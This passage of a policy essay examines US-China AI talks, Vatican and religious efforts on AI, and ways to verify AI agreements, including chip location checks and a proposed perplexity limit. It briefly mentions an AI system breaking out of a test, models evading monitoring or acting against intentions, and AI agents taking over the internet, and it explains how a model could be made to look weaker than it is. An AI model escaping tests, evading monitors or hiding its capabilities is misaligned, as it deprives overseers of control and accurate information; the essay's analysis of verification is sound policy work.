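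So far, the people crediting the dialogues are their participants and organisers. For the remaining links, we would need testimony from someone who had no part in the dialogues, such as a White House or Foreign Ministry official who prepared the 2023 summit.

Biden and Xi would probably have agreed to some kind of AI talks without Track II, though perhaps later, because other events had made AI hard to leave off the agenda by November 2023. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so AI was already a major dispute between the two countries. Two weeks before Biden and Xi met, both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Official preparations also took months, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

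The Geneva meeting also counts against a strong version of the claim. Ryan Hass, who has worked on the Brookings dialogue for seven years, calls the official meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026). He was criticising the Biden administration, but if unofficial experts had laid the groundwork for more than four years, we would expect the two governments to have arrived with similar agendas. The experts may have helped get AI onto the presidents' list without preparing officials for the talks that followed.

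### Human control over nuclear weapons

The clearest official result of the Biden years came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, says the Geneva talks "produced" this agreement. The talks did come first, but the newsletter gives no evidence that they led to the agreement.

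Unofficial experts had been discussing the subject too. Shanahan mentioned AI in nuclear command and control as a reason for the Thailand meeting, six months before the statement. But the United States, Britain and France had already said, in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The phrase "human control" therefore isn't proof of Track II influence, because American officials could have copied it from their own government's paper.

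MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that neither country changed its policy. In their view, each had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. If this is right, both sides gave up very little by making the statement, and unofficial experts could have affected at most its timing and the Chinese government's willingness to make it jointly.

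A joint statement can still be useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS wants to extend the current one to Britain, France and Russia and to add detailed rules for assessing risks. Both would be easier now that the two presidents have endorsed the principle. But the statement leaves open how much AI a country may use in warning systems or in the advice that reaches its president, so a country could comply with the wording even if the person deciding had ten minutes and saw only what an AI system reported.

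### A match in 2026

The closest match between an unofficial proposal and an official agreement came in 2026. On 12 May, just before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS and a leader of its dialogue with Brookings, published modest proposals for the two countries. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, she called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested steps including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way to communicate about AI incidents. In September the governments agreed on an incident channel. In November Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

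This is better evidence than the title of the Brookings article, because Xiao wrote down specific proposals months before the governments adopted similar ones. But it is still weak evidence. Hotlines have been a standard remedy for misunderstandings between rivals since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and several other people proposed something similar for AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also called for incident reporting that May, and MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a looser version in July. According to Stan, the American side proposed an alert system in the talks before the Washington summit. If Xiao's work had an effect, it was probably to make the idea easier for Beijing to accept.

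The decision to resume talks has an even stronger rival explanation. On 7 April the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Bessent's comments in an interview during the May summit support their view. He described Mythos as a "step function jump" in power and said the two countries would discuss how to keep such models from non-state actors.

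Two Chinese figures had called for cooperation before Mythos. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai, of a government research academy, asked for official talks to resume, and at Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. But Geopolitechs says that before the summit the Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks. Unofficial experts had been making their case for years, so their advocacy cannot explain why Washington changed course in May. It may still help to explain why both governments could find practical proposals quickly once they wanted some.

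### Arguments about the talks

R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, defends it on fairly modest grounds. He says that people in government rarely have time for long studies of a new technology, and that outsiders can explore ideas that governments can walk away from. He does not think a Track II dialogue can ever claim better access than official diplomats have. Hass adds that progress is "jagged": meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then there are sudden improvements. He may well be right, but his argument, like Jones's defence of long dialogues, fits almost any record. Hass's Chinese counterparts, the Tsinghua organisers Xiao and Zhu, are less positive about the early years. They write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" as the two countries' strategic differences grew.

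*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials give a more self-interested reason for official talks: Washington can use them to learn about China's advances and weaknesses in AI. China can learn about the United States in the same way. The anonymous official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would deliver the Americans' message faster. This reasoning makes sense for arguments about safety, but not for details of what a country's AI systems can do.

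Critics think talking can be a substitute for acting. As Kimmel summarises their case, China gains from long negotiations because they delay American measures, and both governments may want a dialogue mainly to have something to announce after a summit. The two sides may also use the same words differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting the state from foreign threats as much as protecting users. Critics can point to Xi's 2015 promise not to support the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. That promise was short-lived and impossible to enforce.

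In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The incident channel for AI could fail in the same way, especially if answering meant admitting that a Chinese system had caused the damage. Kimmel accepts many of the critics' points but thinks they rule out only ambitious agreements, not agreements on risks that both countries would like to reduce.

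The dispute over chips is harder to separate from the talks. At Geneva, China protested against the US restrictions, and American hawks fear that it will ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. Some Chinese fear that the United States will use safety to hold China back. Kimmel cites an article in which Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and Cai warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into safety rules that the United States had written alone.

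MacCarthy and Schonander want chip restrictions left out of the AI talks. Holding the September session inside a round of trade negotiations made that harder, because trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions. So far, China does not seem to have gained any relief from the restrictions. The US Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on military AI.

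Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for importance and likelihood of progress. The former officials thought only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in freely shared software, had a better than even chance of progress. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

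Members of the unofficial group may know better what Chinese experts would accept, or they may be hopeful because pessimists do not volunteer for such work. The results are only a rough guide, because Kimmel found most of the respondents through personal contacts and, in a group of six, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 raises the average by a third of a point. When Kimmel combined importance with feasibility, nuclear risk again scored well, as did the danger that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, controls on models that could be used that way, and threats from non-state actors. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful model, and they can discuss that threat without either giving up an advantage over the other.

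## The Vatican and other religious bodies on AI

On 28 September 2026, four days after China announced the first government session on AI, a reporter asked Pope Leo XIV what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe. He replied that people need to "sit down and talk about" the problem, according to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet, but did not offer to mediate between the two governments. The Vatican had already been holding meetings with such groups for more than six years.

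### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body for bioethics that is separate from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it with the academy, and Cisco signed in 2024. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The document includes no way to check whether they follow these principles.

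Microsoft gave up nothing by signing the Vatican's text, which closely resembled six principles the company had published in 2018: transparency, inclusiveness, accountability, fairness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. Given the similarity, Microsoft probably influenced the text more than the Vatican influenced Microsoft, unless both adopted ideas that were common at the time.

The protests over George Floyd's killing probably explain IBM's retreat from facial recognition better than the Rome Call does. The Rome Call, which IBM had signed, singled out facial recognition as a technology that needs regulation, and four months later IBM told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. But IBM's letter was about racial justice and policing, and it came two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed Floyd. Two days after the letter, Amazon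 suspended police use of its own software for a year, though it had not signed the Rome Call.

The academy's president sees the call as a success, saying in Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) that it finds "very strong confirmation" in the current debate about AI. The debate may confirm the call's warning, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

### A Vatican note and a papal encyclical

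In January 2025 two Vatican departments published a longer document, the Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which argues that AI is a product of human intelligence and not another form of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and humanity* (2025), a summary by UISG, an association of women's religious orders, the document accepts that AI could help nations seek peace but calls its use in autonomous weapons a "serious ethical concern". The document also repeats Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever decide to kill a human being.

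Francis died that April. His successor, Leo XIV, named AI as one of the main challenges facing humanity within days of his election. He made it the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (Leo XIV, 2026). A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* describes the encyclical's scope and authority as its main advance. *Antiqua et Nova* came from Vatican departments, while an encyclical carries the full weight of papal teaching.

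Leo wants governments to regulate AI firmly and developers to slow down. On concentrated power, he argues that technical ability gives nobody a right to govern. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week*, finds parts of the encyclical closer to a set of regulations than to theology. Leo asks that data be treated as a common good and not remain entirely in private hands, that legislators set age limits to protect children, and that platforms be accountable for what happens on them. A company that complied with the data request would lose something valuable, so it would be unlikely to have planned the change already. That makes the request a better test of the pope's influence than the Rome Call.

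Leo said more about weapons and international rules when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026), he thought the ethical principles were already clear and the most urgent task was to find international institutions able to apply them. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain remedies. He did not say which institutions should do this or what powers they would need, which are the points governments disagree about most.

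The pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports his warning that a person on a target list may become "a mere data point". His standard for oversight is stricter than the one the US treasury secretary described after the Shenzhen summit in November, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. An officer could meet the treasury secretary's standard by approving an operation without looking at any of the names on its target list.

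### Who comes to the meetings

The pope presented the encyclical in May beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, chaired the event, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*. In July Parolin signed a message on Leo's behalf to AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Mercy World (2026) quotes its assurance of "the Holy See's presence and openness to dialogue". The Vatican was thus offering to join talks that others would organise.

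That month, a symposium at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence, drew more influential guests. Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates, 30 former heads of state and government, and 20 AI experts, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The meeting led to a declaration on AI, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which laureates signed in Rome on 16 July, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*.

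In September the Italian office of the UN-founded University for Peace held the AI4Peace conference in Rome, with the Academy for Life and the Pontifical Lateran University as partners. Leo sent a short message. The conference closed with the founding of an association, which Montanari (2026) describes in *Intelligenza artificiale e Pace, nasce a Roma AI4Peace* as a permanent network of institutions, researchers, diplomats and civil society. The Vatican was a partner in this conference, not its main organiser, although Stanciuc's title credits it with building "permanent machinery".

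Most recently, on 2 December, Leo asked Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", as OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026) reports. The day before, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau, which won the prize in 1910, had warned that nuclear powers were raising the danger of a fatal miscalculation by using AI in their armed forces. He called the encyclical perhaps the most valuable warning of all.

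The Vatican has therefore made contact with the AI companies, which is the first step toward any influence. Its contact with governments is weaker. OSV News names only one serving president among the December speakers, the president of Timor-Leste. Former presidents can contact their successors but no longer make the decisions.

It is also unclear who influences whom. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI, co-organised the October meeting. In March 2023, more than three years before the encyclical, it had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Its chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, took part in the meeting and praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026), another participant,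 calls Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI" among prominent world leaders. These scientists were praising a pope for views they already held, and they may well have helped him reach some of them, as doctors and physicists helped John Paul II in 1981.

### Other faiths

A member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the head of an Islamic peace forum in Abu Dhabi signed the Rome Call in January 2023. In July 2024, leaders from religions including Buddhism, Hinduism and Sikhism signed it at a conference in Hiroshima that Jewish, Muslim and Japanese interfaith groups helped to host. These signatures make it harder to dismiss the Rome Call's principles as Catholic doctrine, but they added no way to enforce the principles.

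American evangelicals took up AI before the Vatican did. In April 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a twelve-article statement of principles on AI. The article on war accepts military AI within the limits of just war teaching. It also denies that anyone can delegate moral responsibility to a machine, a position the pope shares.

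Evangelicals also have access to Trump that the pope lacks. In an open letter in May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors who had advised him in his first term, supported American leadership in AI but warned him against smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. Sixteen months later Trump was calling fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". The pastors evidently did not persuade him, though they may have influenced other people in his party.

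In June 2026 a Future of Life Institute project on traditional religions convened religious leaders, computer scientists and policy specialists in Washington. Vish and Khan, who attended, say in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (2026) that the discussion centred on *Magnifica Humanitas*. So people of several faiths were using a Catholic text a month after its publication, though at a meeting whose organiser shared many of its concerns.

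### Looking for effects

Leo's own evidence of an effect is modest. He said that since May the Vatican had heard from people who wanted to join a broader conversation about AI, according to a longer version of Winfield's story (Associated Press, 2026). Neither Winfield nor OSV News mentions a law or company policy that followed from the encyclical.

Companies began to call for a slowdown after the pope asked for one, and by September Anthropic and several others had done so. Anthropic's co-founder had also helped to launch the encyclical, so both the timing and the contact are consistent with the pope having influenced them. But the companies had a more direct reason, which was what their own systems could do. Winfield reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was warning that within six to twelve months AI might lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet. A company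 that believes this would not need the pope's urging to call for a slowdown, although his support may make its request look less self-serving.

The agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions came three weeks after Leo's October speech, but the timing is also weak evidence that the speech influenced it. American policy had required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, and the two countries had made their statement on nuclear weapons while Francis was still pope.

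The best case for Vatican influence on law is a European treaty. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Francis asked governments to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. That May the Council of Europe adopted the first one, which the Holy See had helped negotiate. But the negotiations had begun in 2022, so his appeal did not start them. The treaty also leaves out national defence, and China did not take part. In June 2024 Francis spoke at the summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and asked its leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not agree to a ban.

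The encyclical could still matter by changing public opinion. Monsignor Paul Tighe, a member of the Vatican's new AI commission, said at an event in Geneva that an encyclical continues its journey when communities receive it and live by it, according to Vatican City State. The American bishops' 1983 letter had a similar effect for about a year. Without comparable surveys from before and after May 2026, nobody can say whether *Magnifica Humanitas* has changed what Catholics think.

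### Washington, the companies and Beijing

The US government's response to the Vatican has been mixed. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Church was better placed than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI. A year later the American ambassador to the Holy See co-sponsored a conference in Rome on AI and work. Trump, however, has stressed staying ahead of China and dismissed the danger that most worries the pope. Leo answered him on the plane without naming him, saying that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that some people had called them that for financial or other benefit.

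AI companies have been friendlier, at least in public. Sending a speaker or signing a list of principles requires little of a company, and it associates the company with an institution that many people trust. Leo seems aware of this. On the same flight, he noted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was introducing guardrails and had previously resisted outside regulation.

China's reaction is harder to judge. The Chinese government's general position is closer to Leo's than Trump's is, since Xi called at Shenzhen for international cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation. China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025. But a government can support international rules without accepting the pope's account of human dignity or his demand for independent oversight of those in power. Qu Dongyu, a former Chinese vice minister, signed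 the Rome Call in 2020 as head of the Food and Agriculture Organization, not on behalf of China.

### Could the Holy See carry messages between them?

The best recent precedent is the restoration of relations between the United States and Cuba. In the summer of 2014 Pope Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro, and that October American and Cuban negotiators met at the Vatican to settle the terms. Both presidents thanked him publicly, which is better evidence of his role than praise from the Church. But the two governments had been talking in secret for about a year before he wrote, and the Holy See had an embassy in each capital.

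The Vatican has no embassy in Beijing. The communist government expelled the pope's representative in 1951, and the Holy See still recognises Taiwan, though it has kept only a junior diplomat there since the 1970s. According to the Berkley Center's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the ambassadors who sponsored the Rome conference in May came from Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United States. Chinese officials would have seen a list of the United States and its partners, including Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not accept as legitimate.

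The Holy See does have one regular channel of communication with Beijing. In 2018 the two sides signed a provisional agreement that gives the pope a say in choosing China's Catholic bishops. They have never published it but have renewed it three times, most recently in 2024 for four years. Parolin, who did much to bring it about, also handles the Vatican's diplomacy on AI, so he could raise the subject with Chinese officials he already deals with.

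The Holy See has also been able to insist on little under the agreement. In April 2023 the Chinese authorities moved a bishop to Shanghai without the pope's consent, and Francis accepted the appointment three months later. Beijing controls the conditions in which millions of Chinese Catholics worship, so the Vatican has a strong reason not to offend it. Some Americans already think the Vatican is too accommodating. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, publicly urged it not to renew the agreement.

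Leo's nationality could help in Washington, where the Holy See has had full diplomatic relations since 1984. He understands American politics, and Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio are Catholic. An American pope may look less neutral in Beijing, although his open disagreement with Trump should reduce that concern. His call for international institutions creates a risk in Washington, because if he endorsed a proposal that China also favoured, American officials could accuse him of taking China's side. The Reagan administration similarly feared that John Paul II might take Moscow's side on missile defence.

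The two governments also have little need for a messenger now. Their presidents meet, their officials have begun to discuss AI, and they have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. A papal envoy would be more useful if those contacts broke down, as the military talks did in 2022. But Chinese officials would then have to be willing to receive him, and they might have things other than AI to discuss with the Vatican.

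Bringing scientists together is more realistic. In February 2017 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences invited Huang Jiefu, a former Chinese vice minister of health, to a conference on organ trafficking, and he came even though the Vatican and China had no diplomatic relations. Critics accused the academy of helping Beijing hide its use of organs from executed prisoners. The academy could probably attract Chinese AI researchers in the same way, at a similar risk to its reputation. Since American and Chinese scientists already meet elsewhere, the main benefit of meeting at the academy would be that the pope could send their conclusions to both presidents, provided he was willing to let them publish.

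## Which conditions of the nuclear cases hold for AI

In the early 1960s American scientists brought their Soviet colleagues an argument about missile defence that few people in Moscow had considered. American AI researchers can seldom bring Chinese colleagues a new argument, because both groups read much of the same published work. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article about limiting AI progress. By 7.15 the next morning, readers in Beijing had a summary in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). China also has its own official list of AI dangers. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a framework in September 2025 that covers loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

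Companies still keep important knowledge to themselves. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that won't let METR publish such evidence is unlikely to let an employee describe it to Chinese competitors.

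Guest and Williams list topics that experts could discuss without revealing much, such as how developers assess a model before releasing it, what outside auditors should check, which "red lines" nobody should cross and how an accident might unfold. The list is sensible, but participants have little private knowledge to add on most of these topics.

Although the argument that AI could become uncontrollable is no longer news, a meeting can still help people judge whether the other side believes what it publishes. A Chinese expert who reads an American warning about uncontrollable AI may suspect it is an excuse to hold China back, and can test that suspicion by questioning the author for two days. Martin thought long questioning of this kind helped persuade the Soviet scientists.

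### Access to leaders and freedom to speak

Soviet scientists had to persuade Brezhnev, Kosygin and a small commission, and some of them knew these people. Asia Society thinks the key question in China is who can make advanced AI understandable to Xi. It points to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who oversees the internet regulator, and expects that regulator's warnings about AI to reach the top quickly. The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including Tsinghua University's Xue Lan and Fu Ying, but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the agencies that run AI policy, so Tsinghua's experts have a clear route to a ministry that can't decide much by itself. Some may have better routes, as Velikhov did through his weapons work, but outsiders can't easily tell.

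American participants can reach officials more easily, but those officials may not stay in their posts. Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel of 2024 did not continue after the change of administration. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the government's main AI testing centre after four days in the job.

Both governments also restrict who can talk. In September 2026 China introduced border rules that let it stop citizens from leaving if they break the law in ways that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) places the rules in the context of a technology race in which each country accuses the other of theft. Bloomberg reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that China had since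 early 2026 limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that the spouses and children of some executives now needed permission too. A Chinese professor may therefore be able to attend a meeting in Europe when an engineer who trained an AI model cannot.

American export rules can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, though they generally exempt published research. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military links from entering the United States. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to China's main network of AI safety institutes, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, and Asia Society expects this to make its participation awkward. Access to the models is even harder to get. MacCarthy and Schonander report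 that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, and that in June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its two newest models.

Pugwash also worked under tight Soviet control, but a physicist could explain why interceptors might speed up an arms race without revealing how any interceptor worked. An engineer explaining why an AI system broke out of a test, however, may have to describe how the company trained it.

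### Companies and the price of agreement

Brezhnev could make promises about Soviet missiles because his government owned them. The most advanced AI systems belong to companies, and Asia Society finds that small teams inside those companies hold the knowledge of how to build and test them. There are exceptions, such as the tests that the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have run on Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But persuading a president is no longer enough, because the president must then get companies to comply. Persuading a company might produce results faster, because a company can change its practices without a treaty, but it may abandon the change if its competitors do not follow.

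The nuclear scientists helped most when leaders had little to lose by accepting limits, as with interceptors but not with multiple warheads. Advanced AI looks more like multiple warheads, because both governments expect great military and economic benefits from it. They would give up much less by warning each other about accidents than by limiting what their companies may build.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. This sharing would not need inspectors, whereas a limit on capabilities would, because each country would gain by cheating on the limit.

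### Seismometers and data centres

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that sets it off. By 1986 seismologists had decades of recordings to compare with a new tremor, and they mainly lacked permission to work near the Soviet test site. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but it sends no distinctive signal abroad. Someone can also copy a finished model onto a few disks.

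The table compares some ways to check an AI agreement with the seismometer.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Where an explosion happened and roughly how big it was | Very small or muffled tests | Proven and in worldwide use |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large data centres are | What the chips are computing | Usable now for finding sites |
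| A register of advanced chips | How many each owner has bought | Smuggled chips and those sold before it began | Makers have sales records, but the two governments share no register |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is near a trusted computer | What the chip is computing | Early software, with no agreement relying on it |
| Records stored on the chip | Whether a training run matches the company's description | Chips without the feature | Research proposal |
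| Auditors inside companies | Training methods, test results and internal use | Whatever staff conceal from them | Voluntary, and companies can redact the findings |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the answer but can't speed it up. An inspector can therefore check an owner's claim about where a chip is, provided the chip has a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

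Finding out what a chip is doing is much harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later ask the company for a full account of the training run, repeat parts of the run and check whether the results match the snapshots. The proposal would require new software on a great many chips, and both governments would have to trust that the software did not leak secrets.

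A limit on computing power would be simpler to check, but it may not catch the right models. In 2023 President Biden required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than this, and many used far less. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, in 29 days. The chips would need perhaps 15 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest data centres use, so satellites would be much less likely to single them out. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so counting chips could help limit a country's total effort even if it missed individual models.

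### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that companies measure the models instead, comparing them by perplexity. The paper included OpenAI's own figures, even though publishing them would help its competitors. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

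A language model predicts text one piece at a time, giving a probability to each piece that might come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text the model has not seen and look up the probability *p* that it gave to each of the *N* pieces that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

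Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered with Anthropic's figures and three objections. The first is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall ability that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

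The published figures support Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If private models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity would at best cut the speed of progress by about half.

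Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if a Z appeared in the test text. An auditor would notice this, so a company would try something subtler. If the model with a perplexity of 8 gave one correct piece of text in every hundred a probability of only one in a billion, its perplexity would rise to about 9.6. It would then look weaker and stay further from the limit, though it would be hardly less useful.

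Gaming perplexity is similar to muffling a nuclear test in a cavern. But caverns are expensive to dig and muffle only fairly small explosions, whereas Kaplan thinks gaming perplexity would cost a company almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give the model extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. Even then, auditors might disagree about what counts as gaming, because a company can have honest reasons to change its training methods.

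Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

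Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, so he has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But Larsen and colleagues, who want AI progress to slow, share his worry about gaming. They still support a limit on perplexity as a first standard that companies could improve, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki did not name a third party. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly if it ended.

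No Chinese company took part in this exchange. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so American researchers could calculate the perplexity of some of them without permission. Chinese researchers could not do the same for the leading American models, and neither side could check what the other had not released.

### Two bureaucracies

Even a good proposal needs a government office that can act on it. By 1963 the United States had an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency with its own specialists. Asia Society finds nothing comparable for AI in either country and describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test advanced models lack power and the agencies with power cannot test them.

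The largest group of government experts in Washington is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority but deal mainly with security. Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has only a small Treasury staff for the job.

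Beijing divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the planning commission, the security services and the armed forces. CAISI's nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. China's commerce ministry, which announced the first official session in September, cannot make the military, security and planning agencies follow a common policy.

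Asia Society's analysis, written before that session, predicts that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" if their agencies aren't capable. The September agreement fits this so far, because it set up a channel for AI incidents without settling how to staff it, but it is too early to say the prediction was right. Agencies may also be weak because governments have little interest in the problem, since governments tend to build offices for problems they want to solve. Determined leaders can bypass the bureaucracy to give a speech or issue a joint declaration, as Kennedy did with his American University speech, but an incident line needs staff to answer it every night.

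The gap could make unofficial experts more useful. Asia Society thinks the Chinese scientists in the safety network, several of whom already meet Western colleagues, are the most likely source of the expertise and trust that official talks will need. It also says American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with them. A dialogue could introduce the two groups, but each government would still need an agency with the authority to adopt any proposal they wrote together.

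### Designing a dialogue whose effect someone could judge

AI incident reporting would be a good subject for a test, because the governments have agreed on a channel but left most of its rules undecided. Suppose a university in a neutral country plans four meetings over eighteen months, starting in early 2027. The numbers that follow are invented.

The university finds 24 qualified people in each country who are willing to attend, and invites half of them by lot. All 48 answer a private questionnaire before the first meeting and again after the last. It describes ten incidents, such as a model breaking into a foreign company's network during a test. They say which incidents a government should report to the other, and how quickly.

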